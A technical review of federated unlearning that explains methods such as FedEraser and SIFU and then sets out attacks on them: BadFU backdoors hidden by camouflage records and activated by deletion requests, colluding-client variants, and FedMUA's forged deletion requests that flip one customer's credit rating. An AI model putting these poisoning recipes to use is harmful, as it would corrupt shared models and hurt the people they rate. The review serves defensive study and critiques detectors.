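# Malicious Clients and Servers in Federated Unlearning

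## How federated unlearning works and where each party can cheat

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many clients, such as hospitals, banks or phones, without gathering the data in one place. Each client trains on its own records and sends a server only its update, which is either the change to the model or the new model weights. The server combines the updates into a shared global model. Federated unlearning later removes a client's influence from that model when the client withdraws or the server expels it. It can remove the influence of chosen records from one client (sample-level unlearning) or of everything the client contributed (client-level unlearning).

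This arrangement keeps the data private but makes cheating hard to spot, because the server never sees the clients' records and the clients never see what it does with their updates.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning, and much of the work on unlearning still assumes their algorithm, federated averaging. A round begins when the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$, the numbers that make up the model. Each chosen client $k$ adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the model's error on its own $n_k$ records, then returns the new weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server averages what comes back, in proportion to the number of records:

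$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of records. A hospital with 9,000 scans gets nine times the weight of a clinic with 1,000. The server never sees the records, so it must rely on each client to report its record count $n_k$, and a client that overstates this number gets more weight.

The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) divides clients into cross-silo and cross-device. Cross-silo clients are a small number of organisations with a lot of data each, while cross-device clients are large numbers of phones or watches, each with only its owner's data. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of each: a clinical model that predicts how much oxygen COVID-19 patients will need, and next-word prediction on Google's phone keyboard. The difference matters for unlearning because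 the server's operator can ask a hospital to help rebuild the model, but a phone that took part in training months ago may never connect again.

In both settings the data are usually non-IID, meaning that their distribution differs from client to client. People type differently, and a cancer centre sees different patients from a village clinic. Honest clients therefore send quite different updates, so an unusual update is only weak evidence of an attack. Ng and colleagues also point out that removing a client with rare data can hurt the global model out of proportion to the client's size.

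### Why clients leave

The usual legal reason is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 17 obliges an organisation to erase a person's data on request if the person withdraws the consent that the processing is based on, the organisation no longer needs the data, or the processing was unlawful. Exceptions include scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) gives the deadline as one month, with up to two more for complex cases. The European Data Protection Board launched a coordinated action on the right to erasure in March 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

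The right to erasure belongs to a person, who may not be a client. A phone owner can request deletion directly, but a patient has to go through the hospital, which then asks the server for sample-level unlearning. Article 17 covers personal data and does not mention models. According to the European Union's dispatch, whether a trained model contains personal data depends on the case, because attackers can only sometimes extract training records from a model.

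A server may also want to remove a client that has poisoned the model. A malicious client can do this by training on false records or by tampering with its update directly. Some poisoning makes the model worse in general, while a backdoor leaves it behaving normally until an input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, and then makes it give the attacker's answer. In the experiments in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a few altered pixels made a model classify a stop sign as a 120 km/h speed limit, and one harmless sentence at the start of a negative film review made a model classify the review as positive. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attack produces the result the attacker wants.

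Servers try to find poisoners by looking for updates that differ from the rest, which works only while most clients are honest. *FedUP* (2025), a method for removing detected poisoners, states this assumption, and its guarantee covers at most $\lfloor (N-1)/2 \rfloor$ malicious clients out of $N$. Wu, Zhu and colleagues observe that an attacker may have taken part in many rounds before the server identifies it, and expelling it does not remove the poison already in the model.

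### Why subtraction is not enough

If the server kept the client's updates, it seems natural to subtract them. A small example shows what goes wrong.

Suppose five clients train a model with a single parameter. Four clients' data pull the parameter towards 1, and the fifth client's data pull it towards 6. The parameter starts at 0 and in each round moves by half the average gap between its value and these five targets. The average target is 2, so the parameter reaches 1 after the first round and 1.5 after the second.

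The server now has to remove the fifth client's contribution. That client added 0.6 to the average in the first round (half of 6, divided by five clients) and 0.5 in the second (half of 5, divided by five). Subtracting both leaves 0.4, or 0.5 if the server rescales the result for the four remaining clients. Retraining without the fifth client gives 0.75.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
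|---|---|---|---|
| All five clients | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Fifth client's updates subtracted | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Subtracted, then rescaled to four clients | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retrained without the fifth client | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The missing 0.25 comes from the honest clients' updates. By the start of the second round, the fifth client had already moved the parameter to 1, where the other four wanted it, so they sent updates of zero. Without the fifth client, they would have started that round at 0.5 and pushed upwards. Their stored updates were computed from a model that the fifth client had helped to make, so arithmetic on the fifth client's own updates cannot correct them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues call this effect knowledge permeation in *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023). The effect is severe in a real neural network. When Wu, Zhu and colleagues subtracted the updates of one of ten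 clients from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 32.9%.

The server could have tried to keep the fifth client's influence out of the model from the start by using robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of outlying updates. The median takes the middle value for each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Krum picks the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. In the example, the median moves the parameter to 0.5 and then 0.75, as if the fifth client had never joined. But the fifth client may not be an attacker. It could be the only hospital that treats a rare disease, and the median would still discard its knowledge. Attackers can also craft updates that stay within the normal range, and published backdoor attacks get past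 both Krum and the median.

### The main families of methods

Exact unlearning means retraining from scratch without the deleted data, or using a method with the same result. Approximate unlearning takes less computation and is meant to come close to that result. Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proved bound on how much its result can differ from that of retraining.

Retraining is the standard for judging other unlearning methods, but it takes computing time and requires the remaining clients to come back and repeat the whole training. Continuing to train without the departed client is no substitute. When Wu, Zhu and colleagues had the honest clients continue training a backdoored CIFAR-10 model on clean data, the attack success rate only fell from 96.2% to 94.3%.

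FedEraser, which Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, presented as the first method made for this problem, replays the training from stored updates and corrects them on the way. During training the server saves every client's update at regular intervals, for instance every second round. After a removal it goes back to the initial model. At each saved round the remaining clients train briefly on the partly rebuilt model, and the server combines the length of the old update $U$ with the direction of the fresh one $\hat U$:

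$$\tilde U = \lVert U \rVert \, \frac{\hat U}{\lVert \hat U \rVert}$$

Saving every second round and halving the local training should make this four times as fast as retraining. In tests with 20 clients and four datasets, it was 3.4 to 4.8 times as fast. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.562, about half a percentage point below retraining, while replaying the stored updates without correction gave 0.408. Liu, Ma and colleagues also ran membership inference, a test that guesses from a model's outputs whether a record was in its training data. It relies on models tending to be more confident about records they trained on. On census data, the test's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) was 0.714 on the original model, 0.563 after FedEraser and 0.571 after retraining.

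These are good results, but FedEraser only partly corrects the updates. It recomputes their direction but keeps their length from the contaminated training. In the five-client example it would stop at 0.5, because the stored updates of the second round have length zero. This extreme case shows why the method comes without a guarantee. Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2022) later tested its speed in *SIFU*. They removed ten clients at a time from a federation of 100, three times in succession, and FedEraser needed more rounds than retraining to get back to a fixed accuracy. The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement with the earlier results, since half of FedEraser's expected gain comes from shorter work within each round, which a count of rounds leaves out. FedEraser also weakens privacy, because the server must keep each client's updates, which McMahan and colleagues argued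 can and should be ephemeral.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues subtract the client's summed updates from the model, which requires storing one running total per client. The subtraction damages the model, so they repair it through knowledge distillation, training it to imitate the original model's outputs on unlabelled data that the server holds. The backdoor should not transfer, because the server's data contain no trigger to activate it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy returned to 84.8%, against 84.3% for retraining, and the attack success rate ended at 2.2%, against 3.8%. No client has to take part, so the method suits removing an attacker who will not cooperate. It looks less suitable for a privacy request, because the repaired model learns from the outputs of a model trained on the data that the client wants removed.

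Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. In *Federated Unlearning* (Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues, 2022), the departing client changes the model to increase its error on that client's data. The client must keep the model within a fixed distance of a reference model built from the other clients' models, so that the rest of what it learned is not destroyed. The remaining clients then run a few ordinary training rounds on the result. The method takes little compute, but it needs the departing client's data and good faith, so it is no use against a client that poisoned the model deliberately.

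Certified methods add random noise to hide whatever influence remains. SIFU, from Fraboni and colleagues, is the clearest example. In every round the server measures how much the average would have changed without client $c$, and it adds these amounts up into a bound $\Psi$ on the distance between the current model and one trained without $c$. On a deletion request it goes back to the latest model for which $\Psi$ was still small enough, adds Gaussian noise, and continues training with the remaining clients. The guarantee is that for any set $S$ of possible models,

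$$P(\text{model with } c \in S) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(\text{model without } c \in S) + \delta$$

and the same with the two models exchanged, where both models have had the noise added. With small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, nobody who inspects the weights can tell with much confidence whether $c$ ever took part.

The noise needs a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;\Psi/\epsilon$. In the five-client example, if the server adds up each round's amount without discounting older ones, $\Psi$ is 0.5 after the first round and 1.0 after the second, while the true distances are 0.5 and 0.75. For $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the standard deviation is almost ten times $\Psi$, so even a return to the first round would add noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8 to a parameter whose value is 1. This is why SIFU goes back to an early model and retrains after adding noise, instead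 of only adding noise to the finished model.

In tests on five datasets, SIFU gave the best balance of forgetting and accuracy on four. It requires storing up to one copy of the model per client, which is feasible for hospitals but probably not for millions of phones. For neural networks, the theory makes earlier contributions count for more as training goes on, but the experiments left out that growth, so the proof does not fully cover them. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, avoid stored updates and report saving up to 97% of retraining time. However, their proof assumes strongly convex losses (roughly, error surfaces with a single bowl-shaped minimum), which neural networks do not have.

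### The stages of a withdrawal

Nguyen and colleagues use the example of a patient who revokes consent at a hospital in a diagnostic network. The withdrawal then passes through five stages.

The hospital makes the request, unless the server is expelling a poisoner, in which case the server starts the process itself. The server cannot see the records, so it cannot easily tell whether they were ever used in training or why the client chose them. A dishonest client can request the deletion of records it never had, or of real records chosen because removing them does harm, such as most examples of one class. It can also train on records whose later deletion will activate a backdoor. Exact methods are also vulnerable. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) examines a protocol that matches retraining perfectly, but only if every deleted record belongs to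 the client that requests its deletion. The server in the paper's tests does not check this.

Removal is mostly the server's work. It holds the stored updates and old models, and nobody else can see whether it used them. The easiest way for it to cheat is to do nothing and report success, or to remove only part of the client's influence. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) gives two motives: unlearning takes computing time, and losing a valuable client makes the model worse. With gradient ascent, the departing client instead does the removal on its own machine and sends the server a finished model, which becomes everyone's new starting point. The server doesn't see how the client made it.

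The remaining clients then help rebuild the model in recovery rounds, during which the server again sees only their updates. An accomplice of an expelled attacker may still be among these clients, and this is a good time to attack because the model is weak and changing fast. Ng and colleagues warn that attackers can send poisoned updates or replay old ones during this phase, and they want authentication and consistency checks to stay on throughout. Methods that rely less on clients, such as FedRecover, in which the server estimates most updates itself, reduce this opportunity but don't eliminate it.

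At release, the server distributes the new global model. The remaining clients now have the models from before and after the removal, and the difference between them contains information about what the server deleted. A curious client can study that difference in private. It can also keep the old model without the server or the hospital knowing. Outsiders who only send queries to the service cannot tell which version it is running.

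The hospital does the check, sometimes with an independent auditor. It has the deleted records and can run membership inference on them, or look for a marker, a distinctive pattern it put into its data beforehand. But it doesn't have the model that honest retraining would have produced, so a test score is hard to interpret. In the FedEraser experiment on census data, membership inference scored 0.571 even on a model that had never trained on the client's records. The server can also invent the figures it reports, or answer the hospital's test queries with a different model from the one it released.

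## Backdoors that appear when a client's data is deleted

A client can plant a backdoor, hide it with other training records, and activate it later by having those records deleted. *Badfu* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) brought this attack to federated unlearning under the name BadFU. It builds on earlier attacks against single servers that hold all the training data. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) used a deletion request to activate poisoned data whose effect had been masked. *UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) and *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) used such requests to activate backdoors.

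Lu and colleagues give the example of a hospital in a diagnostic network that wants the shared model to rate its X-rays as low-risk. The hospital adds a subtle pattern to them as a trigger, hoping to reduce insurance audits or shift high-risk patients to other hospitals. An ordinary backdoor would work as soon as training ended, so the server might discover it when testing the finished model, whereas BadFU's backdoor is still mostly inactive at that point.

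### How a client builds the backdoor and its cover

The attacker chooses a trigger $\tau$ and a target label $y_t$, then takes two separate samples of its own records. It adds the trigger to every record in both samples. It changes the labels to $y_t$ in the poison set $D_{bd}$ but keeps the true labels in the camouflage set $D_c$. Camouflage data are training records that cancel a backdoor's effect until someone deletes them.

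During training the attacker behaves like any other client. In each round it trains on its clean records $D_1$ and on both sets, and it sends the server the resulting update without tampering with it. Its local loss, the error that training reduces, has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_1} \ell(x,\,y)}_{\text{clean}} + \underbrace{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{bd}} \ell(x+\tau,\,y_t)}_{\text{backdoor}} + \underbrace{\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell(x+\tau,\,y)}_{\text{camouflage}}$$

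The clean part of the loss keeps the model accurate on ordinary images. The backdoor part trains it to output $y_t$ when it sees the trigger, and the camouflage part trains it to ignore the trigger. After training, the attacker asks the server to unlearn $D_c$. The request is valid because the records belong to the attacker, who trained on them. Unlearning removes the camouflage part and leaves the other two, which together are the loss of an ordinary backdoor attack.

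A simplified calculation shows why the amount of camouflage matters. Suppose there are $P$ poison records and $C$ camouflage records, and the model gives an image with the trigger the target label with probability $q$ and its true label otherwise. The error on these records is $-P\ln q - C\ln(1-q)$, which is smallest at

$$q = \frac{P}{P+C}$$

$q$ is one half when there is as much camouflage as poison, and one third when there is twice as much. Deleting the camouflage reduces $C$ to zero and raises $q$ to 1.

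Camouflage probably works better in a federation than on a single server, because the server also averages the attacker's update with updates from clients that don't train on the backdoor. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) tested a similar attack on a single server, with a little random noise added to the camouflage images. With equal numbers of poison and camouflage records, the model still assigned 52% to 63% of triggered CIFAR-10 images to the target class, depending on the trigger. In BadFU, the rate was about 40% with only half as much camouflage as poison. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

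BadFU takes little preparation. The attacker only has to add the trigger to some images, whereas Huang and colleagues rely on a substitute model to design their camouflage.

A client that is still taking part in training could drop the camouflage at any time without a deletion request. The request becomes useful once training has ended, because it makes the server resume training a model that has already passed its tests and gives the attacker a legitimate reason to ask for this.

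### Results across models and unlearning methods

Lu and colleagues simulated five clients, one of them malicious. In the main experiments, most of each client's data came from a few classes, and the attacker held most of the records of the target class. It poisoned less than 2% of all training data (850 records on CIFAR-10). The trigger was either a 3-by-3-pixel patch in a corner of the image or a watermark-like pattern blended into it. An attack succeeds when the model assigns a triggered test image from another class to the target class. Each result is the average of three runs, and the table shows the results for the patch. VGG-16 and ResNet-18 are standard image classifiers, and CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

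| Data and model | Unlearning method | Success before deletion | Success after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Retraining | 21.55% | 99.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | FedEraser | 21.55% | 90.76% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SIFU | 14.69% | 85.59% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Retraining | 11.33% | 91.02% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | FedEraser | 11.33% | 49.23% |
| CIFAR-100, twice as much camouflage as poison | Retraining | 26.84% | 99.21% |
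| CIFAR-100, twice as much camouflage as poison | FedEraser | 26.84% | 66.10% |

Accuracy on ordinary images does not reveal the backdoor. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was 84.84% before the deletion and 83.90% after retraining, compared with 85.64% in a federation without an attacker. The backdoor was not fully hidden before the deletion, since the model already assigned about a fifth of triggered images to the target class. But a server can measure that rate only if it knows the trigger.

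FedEraser and SIFU normally remove whole clients, but BadFU works only if the server removes just the chosen records. The attacker must also stay in the federation and keep training on the poisoned data while the server rebuilds the model. The backdoor therefore comes mostly from the attacker teaching it again during the rebuild.

The attack also worked with FedU, a method in which the client estimates the influence of its deleted records and subtracts it from its update. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack's success rate rose from 24.11% to 60.12%. The watermark was less effective than the patch on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, with success rates of 70.30% after retraining and 53.72% after FedEraser. When Lu and colleagues used a different non-IID split of the data among clients, these rates rose to 92.22% and 83.55%.

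More camouflage hides the backdoor better before deletion without weakening it afterward. When the attacker increased the camouflage from half the amount of poison to twice the amount, the attack's success rate before deletion fell from about 40% to under 20% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The rate after deletion stayed above 90% on MNIST and around 80% on CIFAR-10. The backdoor was less well hidden on CIFAR-100, where the success rate before deletion was 39.62% with equal numbers of poison and camouflage records, and 26.84%, as shown in the table, with twice as much camouflage.

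The attacker also controls when the backdoor appears, because an honest client's unlearning request leaves the camouflage in place. After such a request, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 21.55% to 10.22% with the patch and barely changed with the watermark (15.85% to 15.24%).

Lu and colleagues report inconsistent success rates after FedEraser. Their text gives 65% for VGG-16 and 50% for LeNet-5, a small network they trained on MNIST, but their table gives 49.23% for VGG-16 and 68.55% for LeNet-5. They seem to have swapped the two models in the text.

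A second mix-up seems to affect FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that keeps each client's model close to the global one. The paper lists its accuracy as 97.52% on CIFAR-10 with the patch, where the other aggregation methods gave about 85% to 87%, and as 83.85% on MNIST with the watermark. The success rates are probably swapped too, because those listed for CIFAR-10 (29.80% before deletion and 99.20% after retraining) almost match those for MNIST with the watermark under federated averaging (28.46% and 98.99%). If so, the paper's remark that FedProx weakens the watermark attack on MNIST actually describes the patch on CIFAR-10. Neither error affects the main ResNet-18 results.

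The bigger limitation is scale, since all the experiments classify small images, and with five clients the attacker strongly influences every average. Lu and colleagues expect an attack on a network of many phones to need stronger poisoning, because each phone takes part rarely and honest clients dilute its influence. Most follow-up work has studied single servers. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit unlearning, cites only one federated backdoor of this kind.

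### Why exact unlearning does not protect

In BadFU, the poisoned data remain after the deletion, so even honest retraining produces a model with a backdoor. Unlearning methods that come closer to retraining usually help the attacker more. In every comparison by Lu and colleagues, the attack had a higher success rate with retraining than with FedEraser. FedEraser reuses the lengths of old updates, which probably preserves some of the camouflage's influence.

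The single-server results of Alam and colleagues show most clearly how deleting camouflage data can restore a backdoor. Averaged over four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, their attack succeeded 99.06% of the time without camouflage, 17.89% with it, and 99.31% after exact unlearning removed it. Unlearning left the server with practically the same model as if the attacker had never supplied camouflage. Di and colleagues had already shown the same effect with retraining from scratch, although their attack used no trigger and made the model misclassify one chosen image.

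A certificate gives the attacker a guarantee too. Let $p$ be the probability that retraining, with the same noise added, produces a model with a working backdoor. Applied to the set of backdoored models, the bound in certified unlearning means that the unlearned model has a backdoor with probability at least

$$e^{-\epsilon}(p-\delta)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.00001$ and $p = 0.99$, this is 60%.

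The usual measures of unlearning quality miss the problem for the same reason. The new model is close to a retrained one, and membership inference should find no more trace of the camouflage records than after retraining. An auditor would pass the model, correctly concluding that the server had carried out the deletion.

If a server tries to remove poison itself but finds and deletes only some of it, the model learns the trigger again from the rest during retraining. In single-server tests in *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024), full retraining healed 40.68% of the poison, while a method that needs only part of the poison to work from healed 93.72%.

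Some approximate methods help the attacker more than retraining would. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked a single server with poison and camouflage records that all kept their true labels. They trained one neural network to generate triggers and another to generate camouflage, using a simulation of the victim's training and unlearning. When the server used gradient ascent to unlearn 250 camouflage records, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 12.67% to 87.87%. A model trained on the poison without camouflage reached only 60.72%. Besides undoing the effect of the camouflage, gradient ascent can push triggered images away from their true labels.

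The finding that honest requests are harmless may not hold for every unlearning method. When Zhao and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn the clean originals of the camouflage images, the attack's success rate still rose from 12.67% to 36.78%. Those originals closely resemble the camouflage images, so an unrelated request would probably have a smaller effect, but the result suggests that a crude unlearning method can activate a hidden backdoor by accident.

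Zhao and colleagues also report that the attack's success rate rose from 8.91% to 89.01% under SISA, an exact method that splits the data into parts, trains a model on each and retrains only the affected ones. This increase is hard to explain. At their settings, deleting 250 records removes about a sixth of the camouflage and leaves five camouflage records for every two poison records. Models they trained with two camouflage records per poison record had a success rate of only 21.84%, and exact unlearning should give a similar result. A trigger tuned to SISA may account for the difference. For now, the results of Alam and colleagues, who removed all the camouflage, are better evidence on exact unlearning.

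### Checks during training and before release

Robust aggregation failed to stop BadFU and made it harder to notice before deletion. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate rose from 6.55% before deletion to 96.33% after it with the median, and from 7.16% to 76.97% with the trimmed mean. Under plain averaging, the rate before deletion was 21.55%. The median result is surprising because the median should discard a single unusual update. One likely explanation is that the attacker's update does not stand out when the clients' data are non-IID. The attacker also holds most of the target class's records, so it has more influence than other clients over what the model learns about that class.

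Lu and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, which scans a finished model. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class. An unusually small change suggests a trigger. In this test, a score below −2 marked a class as suspicious. Before the deletion, BadFU's target class scored −0.12, so the scanner missed it. But the test doesn't show how well BadFU hides, because Neural Cleanse also missed an ordinary backdoor with no camouflage (−0.71), flagged an innocent class in a clean model (−2.24), and gave different scores on repeated runs.

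The server could scan again after each deletion, when the backdoor is active and should be easier to find. Single-server tests by Alam and colleagues give this some support. Neural Cleanse detected their patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 when there was as much camouflage as poison and the backdoor's success rate was 63.40%, but missed it when there was three times as much camouflage as poison. Two other detectors showed the same pattern. Alam and colleagues ran the scans only before deletion, but a fully active backdoor should be at least as visible as a partly active one.

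Tests on active backdoors are less encouraging. Neural Cleanse missed the ordinary backdoor in the federated experiment, and Zhao and colleagues got poor results from two other defences, STRIP and fine-pruning, after deletion. STRIP blends an input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable, but on CIFAR-10 the scores of clean and triggered images still overlapped heavily. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate. It weakened the backdoor only after removing so many that ordinary accuracy fell substantially.

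A second scan therefore needs a better detector. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) presents one candidate, SURA, which inspects each client's model before the server combines them. It pushes each model to unlearn a few clean images that the server holds, then looks for models whose errors change differently from the rest. With ten such images, six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-100 had an average success rate of 0.53%. Against BadFU, the server would have to run such a check during the recovery rounds, when the attacker's update carries the backdoor without its cover. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) instead proposes unlearning the backdoor itself, and assumes that most clients are honest. A server could apply such a method after each deletion, before releasing the model.

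The server should also scan the model it is about to replace. *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, by Song, Zhao and colleagues, reverses the order of the attack. The attacker first uses an active backdoor, then requests the deletion of some of its poison records, which weakens or removes the backdoor. A scan of the new model may then find nothing, but the server can still investigate if it has kept the old one.

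Lu and colleagues suggest examining the records in a deletion request, as do Alam and colleagues. In federated learning the server cannot see these records, and an attacker that ran the check on its own machine could falsify the result. Even when a single server holds all the data, inspection may reveal little. The camouflage images used by Zhao and colleagues look ordinary and have correct labels. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes an attack that strengthens a weak backdoor by deleting records that contain no poison. One of the attacks by Liu and colleagues needs no poisoned training data. The attacker works out which of its ordinary records to delete and which trigger will then work. When the attacker controlled a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data, this attack succeeded 72.3% of the time after unlearning with a gradient-based method.

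Lu and colleagues also propose adding random noise during unlearning, to limit how much the deleted records can change the model. Their result with SIFU, which already adds noise, suggests that this would not be enough, because the attacker can teach the model the backdoor again during the training that follows.

### Removing the whole client

BadFU depends on sample-level unlearning, because the attacker needs to delete the camouflage samples and keep the poisoned ones. A server could respond to every deletion request by removing everything that client contributed. Retraining without the client would then remove both sets, leaving nothing to create the backdoor. The server would not need to find the trigger or judge the client's motives.

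Removing a client's entire contribution whenever it requests a deletion would also hurt honest clients. If one patient withdrew consent, the network would lose what it learned from all the hospital's other patients, and hospitals might become reluctant to pass on requests. Letting the hospital rejoin immediately would restore that knowledge, but it would also let an attacker return with its poisoned data and without the camouflage data, which would recreate BadFU. The server would need to screen a returning client's updates before accepting them.

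Two colluding clients could get around the rule. Client A trains on the poison and client B on the camouflage. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their weights in the average, their combined contribution to the global model's gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, is

$$p_A \nabla \mathcal{L}_{bd} + p_B \nabla \mathcal{L}_c$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$ and $\mathcal{L}_c$ are the backdoor and camouflage parts of the loss. A single attacker produces the same kind of sum inside one update. When B withdraws, the server removes everything that B contributed, and A's poison stays. B's request is a complete withdrawal, so the server has even less reason to suspect it, and A never has to make a request at all.

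Splitting the work has drawbacks for the attackers. The two parts now cancel only when the server averages the updates, and they cancel less exactly if each client trains for several passes over its data before sending its update. In every training round, A's update also contains the backdoor with nothing to cancel it, so a check such as SURA, which examines individual clients, has many more chances to detect it. Robust aggregation might discard one of the two updates, so that the other is no longer canceled. Lu and colleagues tested only a single attacker, so it is unknown how well the split version works.

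Whole-client removal is therefore most useful where a second identity is hard to obtain. In a network of hospitals under contract, the members are known, so an attacker would have to recruit or compromise another institution. Whole-client removal is less useful in a network of phones, where one person may own two.

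## Forged deletion requests that change predictions or lower accuracy

In BadFU, the attacker asks to delete records that it really trained on. A client can also forge a request by naming records that were never in the training data or by altering real ones before asking for their deletion. Some forged requests are meant to change a single prediction, such as one person's credit rating, while others are meant to lower the accuracy of the whole model.

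### What the server sees of a request

The server never sees the records, so it can judge a deletion request only by what the client sends. Depending on the unlearning method, the client sends either an update that it claims to have computed without the deleted records or a numerical summary for the server to subtract.

Suppose a server stores only the sum and the number of its clients' values, and publishes their average. Four records with the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a sum of 20 and an average of 5. If the owner of the 8 withdraws it, the average should fall to 4. If the owner instead asks the server to delete a record with the value 14, which never existed, the server subtracts 14 and publishes an average of 2. The server subtracts correctly in both cases, but it cannot tell from the sum of 20 whether 14 was ever part of it.

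The protocol in *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* has the same weakness on a larger scale. Each client uses a fixed network to turn its images into lists of features, then sends the server two matrices of sums over those features and the images' labels. The server adds or subtracts the matrices and recalculates a simple classifier. A malicious client can request a deletion with matrices computed from features that no real image would produce, and those matrices still have the correct form.

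A loss of accuracy after a deletion request does not prove that the client forged the request. As *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) points out, even perfect retraining can make a model worse because less data is left, and in a large system malicious requests arrive mixed with ordinary ones.

### How FedMUA changes one person's prediction

*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes competing banks that train a credit-rating model together. One bank wants the model to give a low rating to a rival's customer who currently has a high one, which would inconvenience the customer and hurt the rival's reputation. The attacking bank cannot change the rival's data, so it sends a malicious deletion request for some of its own records.

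It starts by looking for the records that do most to support the correct rating of the victim. For this it uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's error on one record would change if another record counted for more in training:

$$I(z, z_t) = -\,\nabla_w L(z_t, \hat w)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_w L(z, \hat w)$$

Here $z$ is one of the attacker's records, $z_t$ is the victim's record with its correct label, $\hat w$ are the trained weights and $L$ is the model's error on a record. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

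- $\nabla_w L(z, \hat w)$ is the gradient on the attacker's record, the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the error on $z$ fastest. Training on $z$ pushes the weights the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
- $H^{-1}$ turns that push into an actual movement. $H$, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average error over the attacker's records curves around the current weights. The weights move further in directions where the curve is shallow.
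- $\nabla_w L(z_t, \hat w)$ turns the movement of the weights into a change in the error on the victim's record.

A negative result means that $z$ helps the model classify the victim correctly. The attacker picks the records with the most negative values and keeps only those that share a label, because records with different labels would counteract each other.

Deleting these records unmodified would have little effect. In a model with one weight, a gradient of 0.4 on the attacker's record, a gradient of 0.5 on the victim's and a curvature of 2, the influence of the attacker's record on the victim's error is $-0.5 \times 0.4 / 2 = -0.1$. Deleting one record out of 1,000 reduces its share of the average by a thousandth, so the victim's error rises by only about 0.0001. Chen and colleagues also found plain deletion ineffective, partly because the update is averaged with those of other clients.

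The attacker therefore alters the features of each chosen record $x_j$ to bring it close to the victim's record $x_t$:

$$x'_j = x_j - \delta_j, \qquad \lVert x'_j - x_t\rVert \le \zeta, \qquad \lVert \delta_j \rVert \le \epsilon$$

The alteration can be no larger than $\epsilon$, and the altered record must end up within $\zeta$ of the victim's. The attacker then computes an update that "unlearns" these altered features and sends it to the server. Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to excessive unlearning, in which the model loses more information about the victim's surroundings than an honest request would remove.

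The FedMUA paper is not entirely clear about what the update contains. It also calls $x'_j$ the "unlearned version" of the record and says that it ends up next to the victim with a different label. On that reading, the update teaches the model a wrong answer at the victim's position, which would make FedMUA a form of data poisoning sent as a deletion request. On either reading, the prediction is wrong and the server receives only an update that the attacker computed.

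### How often the attack succeeds

Chen and colleagues tested FedMUA on Purchase (shopping records in two classes), MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two clients were malicious, and their requests covered 0.3% of their records, or roughly nine images per attacker on MNIST with 20 clients. The server used either FedEraser, with 20 clients, or KNOT, with ten. KNOT, by Su and Li, sorts clients into clusters and aggregates each cluster separately, so a deletion requires retraining only one cluster. It suits asynchronous training, where the server does not wait for every client.

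The attack succeeds when the new model assigns the target record any wrong class. The results in the table are averages over four aggregation rules: plain averaging, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

| Data across clients | Unlearning method | Purchase | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | FedEraser | 89% | 80% | 91% |
| Evenly spread | KNOT | 94% | 88% | 94% |
| Evenly spread | Average of both | 91% | 84% | 93% |
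| Non-IID | FedEraser | 83% | 48% | 85% |
| Non-IID | KNOT | 58% | 50% | 83% |
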